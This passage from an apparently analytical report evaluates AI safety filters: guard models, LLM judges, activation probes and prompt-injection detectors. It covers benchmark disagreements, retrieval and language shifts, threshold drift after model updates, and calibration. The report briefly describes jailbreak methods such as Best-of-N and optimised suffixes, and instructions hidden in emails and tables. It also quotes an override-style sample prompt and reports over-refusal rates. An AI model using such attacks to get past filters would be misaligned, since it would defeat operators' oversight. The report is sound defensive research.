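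General models vary widely in quality, and an operator can't assume that any of them will work well as a filter. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open general models and four guard models on the same 1,400 or so items, half of them harmful. The general models were small and fairly old. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. All four guard models had lower false-alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. Two of OpenAI's small commercial models, included for reference, had false-alarm rates of 6% and 10% and missed 25% and 19% of harmful items, respectively. So guard models may not raise fewer false alarms than better LLM judges.

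For images, sound and other media, the evidence currently favours general-purpose models. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), two of the top three moderators were general-purpose, and the best score was 91.9, compared with 86.0 for the best fine-tuned guard model.

### Why the rankings disagree

The same filter can score very differently from one test to another. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was almost perfect in BELLS-O but classified only 76% of items correctly in the GuardZoo test. Policies and thresholds explain part of such gaps. The rest comes from how each team chose and labelled its items, how many were harmful, how it prompted the models, and what the models had seen in training.

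**Disputed items.** Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, so their test contains only requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. For *CircleGuardBench*, White Circle had three language models check each response and discarded the responses on which the models disagreed. Both choices give cleaner labels and an easier test. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps disputed items. Its test set, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 items from nine existing datasets, which three commercial models relabeled under one policy with 15 categories. Mo and colleagues kept the models' label when all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and had people decide the other 12,327 items (38%). They describe the set as human-annotated, but people decided only those disputed items.

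An item can be disputed even when it is labelled well. When Hu gave two large models the original policy for 150 items, the models' verdicts agreed closely with the published labels (0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that readers who work from the same written policy mostly agree, at least about items that earlier teams chose to publish, and that much of the conflict between datasets comes from differences in policy.

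Hu calculated which of six general models would do the least damage as the share of harmful content varies. When misses and false alarms are equally bad and at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo 2 does best because it raises the fewest false alarms, even though it misses 54% of harmful items. On a test where half the items were harmful, it came fifth.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is one of the few comparisons that include a realistic mix of toxic and harmless prompts. The benchmarking firm partnered with Nvidia on the study and tested several Nvidia models, but says it did the analysis independently. Of the 7,232 prompts, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. The headline figure is the average F1 over three datasets with equal weight, so the 450 prompts of XSTest count for as much as all of ToxicChat. A filter that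 does well on XSTest's hand-written prompts can therefore make up for weak results on ToxicChat's real conversations.

**Prompt format.** A guard model has a fixed prompt template, but someone has to write an LLM judge's instructions. Waibl and colleagues tried three versions on four general models. GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time with a one-line question and 86% with a longer policy-style prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 75% to 85% with the longer prompt. The team used the one-line question for every general model, which treats the models alike but lowers Claude's score by about ten points. Hu found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" turned strict models into lenient ones, or the reverse, in 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

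Guard models that accept a policy raise the same problem. Artificial Analysis wrote one guideline for ShieldGemma, covering more than the four types of harm that Google advertises for it, and another policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. It published these policies, but different wording might have changed how the models ranked.

**Overlap with training data.** The training data of WildGuard and Nvidia's guard model Aegis overlaps with the test sets of the same names, which many comparisons use. Hu reports the affected results separately. GuardZoo draws half of its items from the same two collections.

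A subtler form of resemblance appeared in BELLS-O, where Ministral 3B initially scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues noticed that another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, so they had those prompts paraphrased. Ministral's score then fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. They infer that Ministral had recognised the other model's style. Language models also wrote Kang and colleagues' items, so similar effects are possible there.

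GuardZoo shows how much a filter can gain from training on part of a test. As shipped, the guard models classified between 45% and 77% of its items correctly. Mo and colleagues then fine-tuned eight of them on part of the set, and all eight reached 87% to 89% on the rest. Even the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which had originally scored below 50%, finished within two points of the best. Most of the original differences therefore reflected how closely each model's training matched GuardZoo's policy and sources, rather than what the models could learn.

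The gain carried over poorly to data from new sources. Mo and colleagues had held back two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. On these, the F1 of the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91 to 37, and that of Llama Guard 3 fell from 90 to 66. Harmful items are rare in ToxicChat, which lowers precision and explains some of the fall, but it can't explain the difference between the two models, since both were tested on the same items.

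### Judging a filter by its own policy

Makers can reply that a filter should be judged on the policy it was built for. Google's team followed this idea by giving ShieldGemma OpenAI's definitions when testing it on OpenAI's test set. Independent researchers partly accept the argument. Hu left a dataset of moral judgements out of the comparison with guard models, and Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task.

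The reply explains Microsoft's zero in finance and why Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of profanity in the test by Harsh and colleagues. Llama Guard has no profanity category, according to a table in *CircleGuardBench* that compares the makers' categories.

It is less convincing where a filter fails on harms that its policy includes. The same table lists hate speech and privacy among Llama Guard's categories. In the first BELLS test, Llama Guard 4 caught 17 of 30 plainly worded prompts about harassment and discrimination, and 13 of 30 about privacy. The samples are small, and CeSIA may define these categories differently from Meta, but GPT-4, given no policy, caught 29 of the same harassment and discrimination prompts and all 30 of the privacy prompts.

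An operator also can't count on closing the gap by giving the filter a new list of categories. On GuardZoo, the guard models had to name which of 15 categories an unsafe item violated. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 4, averaged over categories, and the best Qwen3Guard result was 27. ShieldGemma did best with 41. After fine-tuning, most of the models scored close to 70. Mo and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of applying unfamiliar categories without training on them.

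Microsoft's service gives a bank's assistant almost no protection against requests for help with money laundering, even if the service works exactly as designed. Public comparisons are good for finding gaps this large before buying a filter, but they are a poor basis for choosing among the top filters, whose ranking changes with the prompt, the labels and the mix of test items.

They are even worse at predicting false alarms. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but Harsh and colleagues' results imply a false-alarm rate of 7% or 46% for the smaller version, depending on how one treats a single label. With only 300 prompts, the larger version's true rate could still be 1%, the rate that made most flags false in the worked case.

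## Experiments that change what the filter reads

Two public tests can differ in their prompts, labels and policies, so it is hard to tell why a filter scores differently on them. Experiments can narrow down the cause by keeping the filter the same and changing one feature of its input, such as the language or the presence of a retrieved document.

Distribution shift can damage a filter in two ways. Suppose a filter gives three harmless requests the scores 1, 2 and 3, gives two harmful ones 6 and 7, and blocks anything that scores 4 or more. If a change in the input adds 2 to every score, the filter will also block two of the harmless requests. But it still scores every harmful request above every harmless one, so raising the threshold to 6 fixes the error. If the change instead lowers the harmful requests' scores to 1 and 3, no threshold can separate them from the harmless ones, and the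 operator needs to retrain or replace the filter.

At a fixed threshold, both kinds of damage look like more errors. Researchers tell them apart with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. Calculating it requires scores, but many experiments record only verdicts.

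### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts, which Young wrote, expressed a harmful aim in the language of research, business or customer service. On the new prompts, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, but only from 56.2% to 49.7% for the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.2. Young, a university researcher who sells none of the models, suggests that they may have learned the public benchmarks, and recommends judging filters by how well they generalise.

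The accuracy figures exaggerate the drop because the new set has a much smaller share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall avoids this problem, and Young's totals are enough to calculate it within narrow limits. The ranges in the table allow for any number of correct answers on the ten harmless new prompts.

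| Guard model (billions of weights) | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

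Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, since its recall fell by more than half. Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. It missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both.

Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but it was right only about half the time to begin with, and some of its errors may not be misjudgements. By Young's count, it let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and correctly refused 49.9%. The remaining 38% or so apparently produced no readable verdict and counted as errors. Granite Guardian and Nvidia's Nemotron guard sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 11.1% and 13.6% of responses respectively. Young warns that such a filter could itself become a source of harmful text. That would happen only if the operator showed users the filter's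 output, but software that receives an answer instead of a label still has to decide whether to block the prompt.

Memorised benchmarks could explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but the new prompts were also much subtler. In another comparison, Young shows a public prompt requesting a script to hijack a computer and mine cryptocurrency beside a new one that reads, "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Many policies would allow that question. Another new prompt tells a shop's assistant to ignore the returns policy and explain how to get a refund on an eight-month-old purchase. There is no reason for a general-purpose guard model to flag this as harmful. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the makers of the guard models might not agree with them.

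Public availability alone didn't make prompts easy, either. The models' average error rate was 57% on a public collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, and 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, another public set. Testing for memorisation would require new prompts that match the public ones in subject, bluntness and policy. Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven and that the gap could come from distribution shift, a learned prompt style or real differences in ability.

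In a separate test, Young kept the prompts the same and changed the instructions around them. Five guard models classified all 1,445 prompts in each of seven formats, six based on particular guard models and one generic. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% with the generic format to 69.3% with the Prompt Guard format, compared with 63.2% with its own. Young proposes that a model's steadiness across formats may indicate how well it generalises. Qwen3Guard doesn't fit this pattern, because it was the steadiest of the five but had the largest drop on the new prompts.

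### Retrieved documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question before the model answers. If a filter reads the combined text, its input includes retrieved material that its test prompts didn't contain.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this extra material changes a filter's verdict. The team, which included researchers at Oracle and Amazon, tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open general-purpose gpt-oss models. They took 6,795 harmful questions from public datasets, added the five most relevant Wikipedia passages to each, and compared the verdicts with and without the passages. They turned off random sampling, so the added text should account for nearly all the changes.

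On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on questions changed, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. The average miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them for the worse, which would add about 19 points to its miss rate. When the filters checked answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. She and colleagues labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

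On 1,569 harmless questions, chosen because filters tend to block them, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages therefore reduced false alarms as well as recall, as raising the threshold would. She and her colleagues suggest that encyclopaedia text makes everything look safer to a filter. This can't be the whole explanation, because 28% of the changes on harmful questions were from "safe" to "unsafe", which a uniform drop in scores would never cause. The passages must also have changed how the filters ranked some questions. Llama Guard 4's changes were mostly in one direction, so a different threshold might help it more than the other filters, though nobody has tested this.

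Random Wikipedia passages also changed the filters' verdicts, and they changed more of Llama Guard 4's verdicts than relevant passages did. One passage of at least 1,000 characters caused most of the changes, and increasing the number to ten added few more for most filters. The older Llama Guard 2 couldn't be tested with eight or ten passages because most of the combined texts were too long for it to process.

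This is only indirect evidence about long conversations, whose length could matter a great deal even if the length of an added document doesn't. In twenty turns of dialogue, unlike in ten encyclopaedia passages, a user might spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Young's prompts were all single messages, so they don't settle the question either.

An operator can avoid part of the retrieval problem by checking the user's question before adding the documents. The documents would then need their own check for planted instructions, and the filter that reads the final answer would still lack any context from the documents.

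### A specialist field

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Bloomberg tested four guard models on prompts from people trying to make the company's financial question-answering systems misbehave. Bloomberg didn't make any of the guard models. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the 10,400 prompts under a policy written for financial firms, and they judged 5,898 of them unsafe. To measure false alarms, specialists wrote another 649 questions of the kind customers normally ask.

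The team ran each guard model as shipped and then with the financial policy written into its prompt.

| Guard model | Recall, as shipped | False alarms, as shipped | Recall, financial policy | False alarms, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| Aegis (Nvidia) | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |

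(False alarms are for the 649 business questions.)

Much of the guard models' low recall as shipped comes from differences between their default policies and those of the firms using them. "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the American stock market, is harmless for a general chatbot, but a financial firm may have to block it because rules govern who can give investment advice. The guard models also missed most attempts to obtain confidential information, which general-purpose policies barely cover.

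If the guard models could follow the new policy, writing it into the prompt should have corrected this. But recall rose substantially only for ShieldGemma, which then flagged ordinary business questions almost as often as unsafe prompts (33% against 35%). Based on its published precision and recall, it flagged only about 12% of the harmless prompts that people had written while trying to trick the systems. An operator who had tested only on those prompts would have badly underestimated how many customers the filter would block.

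Gehrmann and colleagues also tested the guard models on a category they were built for, which includes violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.94 on its maker's own test. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55, and Aegis from 0.76 to 0.58. Lower precision may explain part of the drop, since only about a tenth of the Bloomberg prompts fall in this category. But recall was also low, at 23% to 46% for the four models as shipped.

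The policies may still differ within this category. None of the models, with either prompt, flagged "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?", a message many policies would allow. After reading samples of the errors, Gehrmann and colleagues concluded that differences in definition don't explain most of the drop. They didn't measure how much these differences do explain, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.34 is probably an upper estimate of the effect of the change of subject on Llama Guard 3.

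The filters did even worse on the systems' answers, which tend to be long and nuanced. As shipped, the four filters caught between 1% and 12% of the unsafe answers.

### Other languages

PolyGuard's developers claim it covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard's developers claim many more. But according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), multilingual training data for guard models relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. A filter trained this way may recognise a translated English threat but miss one that a native speaker would write.

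Translating the same test prompts into several languages isolates the effect of language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports such an experiment, which measured how often two chat models refused requests, not how well a filter works. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The other model refused unsafe prompts at a largely stable rate across languages, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the other 11 languages. So changing the language can make one model too permissive and another too strict. The Llama result may carry over to some filters, since Nvidia built one of its guard models on Llama 3.1.

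Newer and larger chat models seem to have mostly overcome this weakness. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment, this time on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 10 languages and 81,900 prompt-response pairs. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese, was within one percentage point of the rate in languages with plenty. This is encouraging for operators who use such a model as a judge, but judging someone else's text is a different task from refusing a harmful request. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study in 28 languages in which models struggled to judge subtle harms such as microaggressions.

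Guard models are usually much smaller, and direct tests of them are less encouraging. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97 in English, but that score is little help in predicting how it would do in African languages.

*CultureGuard* (2025) tests training as a remedy by comparing two guard models built on the same base, one trained on English examples and the other on examples in several languages. Averaged across the languages in the team's own test set, the English model's F1 was 64 and the multilingual model's was 82. Using the team's own test set could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because PolyGuard, a multilingual model from another team, scored 85 on the test's prompts, about the same as CultureGuard's final version.

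### Emails, tables and tool calls

Filters for agents have to read emails, spreadsheets and structured commands as well as chat. Mozilla.ai, which makes free software for running other developers' guard models, tested ten prompt-injection detectors for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. The attacks came from BIPIA, a public set of instructions hidden in realistic documents. The team tested 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables with hidden attacks, and compared each set with the same 11,248 harmless chat prompts.

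| Detector | Recall, emails | Recall, tables | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |

Sentinel almost completely stopped detecting attacks when they were in tables instead of emails. It flagged tables containing attacks less often than it flagged harmless chat prompts, so lowering its threshold enough to catch most of the attacks would also have blocked many harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 had the same problem.

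Mozilla.ai's team considered PIGuard the best of the ten and permissive enough for harmless prompts, but the precision they report implies that it flagged about a quarter of those prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 0.3% in BELLS-O and about 30% in Liu's replay of harmless tool outputs. Depending on which harmless texts it reads, PIGuard can therefore raise almost no false alarms or so many that it is barely usable.

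The test also used only emails and tables that contained attacks, and its harmless texts were all chat prompts. A detector could therefore get 100% recall on the emails by flagging every one, even if it couldn't recognise an attack. Including harmless emails and tables, which make up most of what a working agent reads, would have exposed this.

The team also asked two small judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, whether an agent had called a suitable function with enough information. The 13,054 test cases mostly concern mistakes rather than harmful actions, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety. FlowJudge caught 4% of the faulty calls and GLIDER 32%. Adding three worked examples to FlowJudge's prompt raised its recall to 52%. FlowJudge's F1 was 0.5 in each of three runs, but its verdicts on individual calls agreed only weakly between runs (0.26 to 0.27, where 0 is chance), so an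 operator could not have detected the instability from the overall score alone.

### When the main model is updated

Some filters, called probes, read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, instead of the text. A probe is a small classifier that needs very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues, whom Shire and Kim cite, say their findings informed the use of such probes in Google's Gemini. Updating the main model changes a probe's input even if users keep sending the same requests.

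Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect across 16 updates of public models. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to the updated model, kept the same probe and threshold, and reran the same test prompts. They used two datasets for two of the updates, which makes 18 cases.

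The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. When a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base model, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, while AUROC hardly changed (from 0.917 to 0.911). The probe still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before, but the update raised the scores of both.

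Missed detections are harder to notice than false alarms. From one instruction-trained version of Mistral to another, recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms nearly disappeared, so users would have had less reason to complain.

Nine of the ten increases involved updating from a base model, which products for the public rarely run. Of the eight updates from one instruction-trained model to another, one more than doubled false alarms and one halved recall. Two in eight is still a high failure rate for an operator who regularly updates models without ever rechecking the threshold.

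With a looser threshold, set to a target of 5% false alarms, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in five cases instead of ten. But operators whose traffic contains few harmful requests need false-alarm rates well below 1%, so they may have to choose the thresholds that updates affect most.

Even brief fine-tuning of the main model can shift the probe's scores. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on a general instruction dataset, and the probe's false-alarm rate rose to 1.6 times its target at the worst of the layers it read. After 25 steps on a dataset of safety examples instead, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. An operator who fine-tunes a model to make it safer could therefore break the filter that protects it.

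The repair is simple if the operator has kept a set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases from the first phase of the study, this brought the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts back to within about 2% of its target, with no new labelling. But in the worst Mistral case, recall was still lower after the reset (35%) than before the update (40%).

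The same stored prompts can show whether a reset is needed. One check, which counts how many of them the old threshold now flags, identified 94% of the damaged combinations of model and layer and correctly cleared 89% of the others. Another check, based on AUROC, found only 2% of the damaged ones. But the stored prompts have to resemble the traffic that matters. After an update of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, false alarms rose by only 17% on the main test set but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which are worded to sound dangerous.

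A guard model that reads text doesn't depend on the main model's activations, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but a new main model will still give it different answers to check. She et al. found that the effect of retrieved passages on a filter depended on which of eight models had written the answer. The model whose answers led to the fewest changes in one filter's output led to the most in another's.

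### Which changes do the most damage, and what repairs it

Sentinel's recall was 80 points lower on tables than on emails, and Qwen3Guard did at least 53 points worse on new prompts than on public ones. The Qwen3Guard figure is less reliable because the new prompts differed in style, difficulty and arguably policy all at once. Mistral's 37-point drop after an update is smaller but much better established, because the prompts and their labels stayed the same. Adding retrieved documents usually causes a smaller drop, about 7 points on average, but it affects every request in a product that adds them. The Bloomberg figures can't be ranked with these because the team didn't run the guard models on a matching set of everyday prompts.

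Resetting the threshold is the easiest remedy and has the best evidence, but that evidence covers only probes that still ranked texts well after the input changed. It might also help a guard model that retrieved documents have made too lenient. It wouldn't help Sentinel on tables or ShieldGemma with Bloomberg's policy, because neither could separate the texts well enough. It also requires a filter that returns a score rather than just a label.

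Better instructions have done little. When She and colleagues told the five filters to ignore retrieved passages, verdicts on answers changed less often for all five, and verdicts on questions changed less often for three. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes in verdicts on questions were for the worse. Asking the larger gpt-oss model to reason at length reduced changed verdicts by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model reached its length limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

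Further training produces larger gains when the new examples resemble the traffic. In the CultureGuard comparison, multilingual training raised F1 by about 17 points. But the GuardZoo experiment showed that such gains can carry over poorly to data from other sources, so a filter tuned on last year's requests could have the same problem when users or products change. None of these teams tuned a filter on a company's live traffic and then measured it on later traffic from the same product, which is the test that would matter most to an operator.

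## Checks of LLM judges against human labels

Measuring how well a filter works on real traffic requires labels, and because human labelling is slow, many teams use an LLM judge instead. Zheng and colleagues gave an early argument for this in 2023, when they reported that strong models such as GPT-4 agree closely with human raters. That result concerned the general quality of answers, as Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) note in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so it doesn't show that a model can tell whether an answer is dangerous. A judge can also agree with itself and with other judges while all of them are wrong, so its agreement with itself, with other judges and with humans should be tested separately.

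### Near chance on the output of attacks

Schwinn and other academic researchers checked four judges against 6,642 answers that people had labelled. They gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They sent some requests unchanged and used four known jailbreak methods on others. One method adds a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. Another, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the same request.

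People read each answer beside the original request and graded it from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted grades of 3 and above as harmful, even if the instructions in the answer wouldn't have worked. This gave 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones. The researchers labelled about a third of the answers themselves and hired people to label the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

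The judges were Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's Aegis, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. To compare them across attacks, the team drew a balanced set of 2,746 answers, on which guessing would be right half the time. Many of the results were close to 50%. Average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. With unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

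A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 0.5. Even at 0.64, if the judge were given one harmful and one harmless answer, it would score the harmless one as more harmful about a third of the time.

Errors of this size can reverse research findings. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it ranked as the least successful once the team corrected for the judge's false alarms. An attack that generates thousands of answers gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless one. The team recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of counting the attack as successful after the first.

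The study is weak evidence about filters that read all of a product's traffic, because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge would have cleared. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, 800 of them plain refusals, and a judge classifies all the refusals correctly but only 110 of the other 200 answers. Its accuracy is 91% on the whole set but 55% on those 200. The selection also excluded any harmful answers that StrongREJECT had missed, so the results don't show how many of them the four judges would have caught.

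The results are more relevant to the second stage of a cascade, which also receives only flagged text. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this dataset were false, and the other judges could barely separate these from the correct flags. In the worked case with 1 harmful request in 1,000, a second check raised precision from 8% to 89%, but that calculation assumed the two checks' errors were independent.

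Another limitation is that all four judges are fairly old models trained for the task, closer to guard models than to a general-purpose model with a written policy. The team left out commercial models, partly because their makers often change or withdraw them without notice. The team also tested the judges on scoring attacks, some of which garble the answers, rather than on blocking live requests.

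### How an apology changes the verdict

General-purpose judges can mistake the usual style of a safe answer for safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 which of two answers was safer. In one test, both answers contained the same text, such as ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, but one began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The correct verdict was always a tie.

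In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, before and after the researchers added the apology to one model's answers. The table gives results for seven of the judges. The preference is the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost. The shift is the change in a model's win rate when its answers began with the apology.

| Judge | Preference for apology, same answer | Shift, different answers (points) | Agreement with people | Votes changed on rerun |
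|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 | 67% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 | 68% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 | 66% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 66% | 6 | 71% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 | 62% | 0.7% |
| Command R | −49% | −8 | 62% | 1.6% |

An operator who chose a judge by its agreement with people would have picked Llama 3 and rejected Command R Plus, even though the apology hardly affected Command R Plus. (Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R Plus.) If most safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can score well on that set by rating answers that contain one as safe.

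Agreement with the human labellers was modest for every judge, and below 60% on self-harm. These results may understate the judges' ability, because the labellers had a detailed rubric and training that the judges didn't get.

A guardrail usually reads one answer at a time, so these percentages don't carry over directly. Swapping the order of the answers shifted results by up to 29 points in the study, which can't occur with only one answer. But an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies might still look safe to a filter. Small changes of style can also raise the miss rate of judges that label single answers, according to work cited by Schwinn and colleagues, including *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025).

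### Whether a confident verdict is a correct one

A filter's mistakes do less damage if its confidence scores show which verdicts are doubtful, because the operator can send those to a person. The scores must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. The team works at universities and made none of the models.

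They measured the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts *N* verdicts into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *B*ₘ is the *m*-th group. Suppose a filter gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 20 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 12 are right. The gap is 20 points in the larger group and zero in the smaller, so the ECE is 16%.

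The lowest averages were 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging answers (MD-Judge). Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On one set of prompts they examined closely, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. An operator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would have sent few, and many errors would have gone unreviewed.

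Calibration also varied with the source of the text. On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. With that F1, at most 13% of its verdicts can have been wrong, so overconfidence can't explain most of the calibration error. WildGuard must often have been right with low confidence, the opposite of the usual problem. Accuracy varied with the source too. Llama Guard 3's F1 on answers to these attacks ranged from 60 to 91, depending on which of ten models had written them.

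The team tried three corrections that don't require retraining. The best known, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled examples, which reduces extreme confidence without changing which label is more likely. It lowered Llama Guard 3's average error on answers from 24% to 22%. Another correction measures how the model scores an empty input and adjusts for that bias. It helped most models a little on prompts but raised WildGuard's average error from 14% to 24%.

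A further experiment suggests why scores for answers can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues replaced the answers to 200 prompts with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 16% when the prompt was harmful and 63% when it was harmless, so it was apparently scoring the prompt rather than the answer. If it does the same with real answers, it will tend to block a polite refusal because the request was harmful.

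Operators of commercial LLM judges often can't make even these corrections. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, many leading models no longer provide output probabilities, and models that state their confidence in words or numbers tend to overstate it. Operators can instead run the judge several times and see whether the verdict changes.

### Judging the same text twice

How often a verdict changes depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely token. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%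 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some variation remains at temperature 0 because a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that these differences can change a verdict only when the judge was nearly undecided. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows changed verdicts confined to a minority of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. All ten verdicts agreed for 40 prompts. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in every run, so a team that looked only at the totals would have missed the instability.

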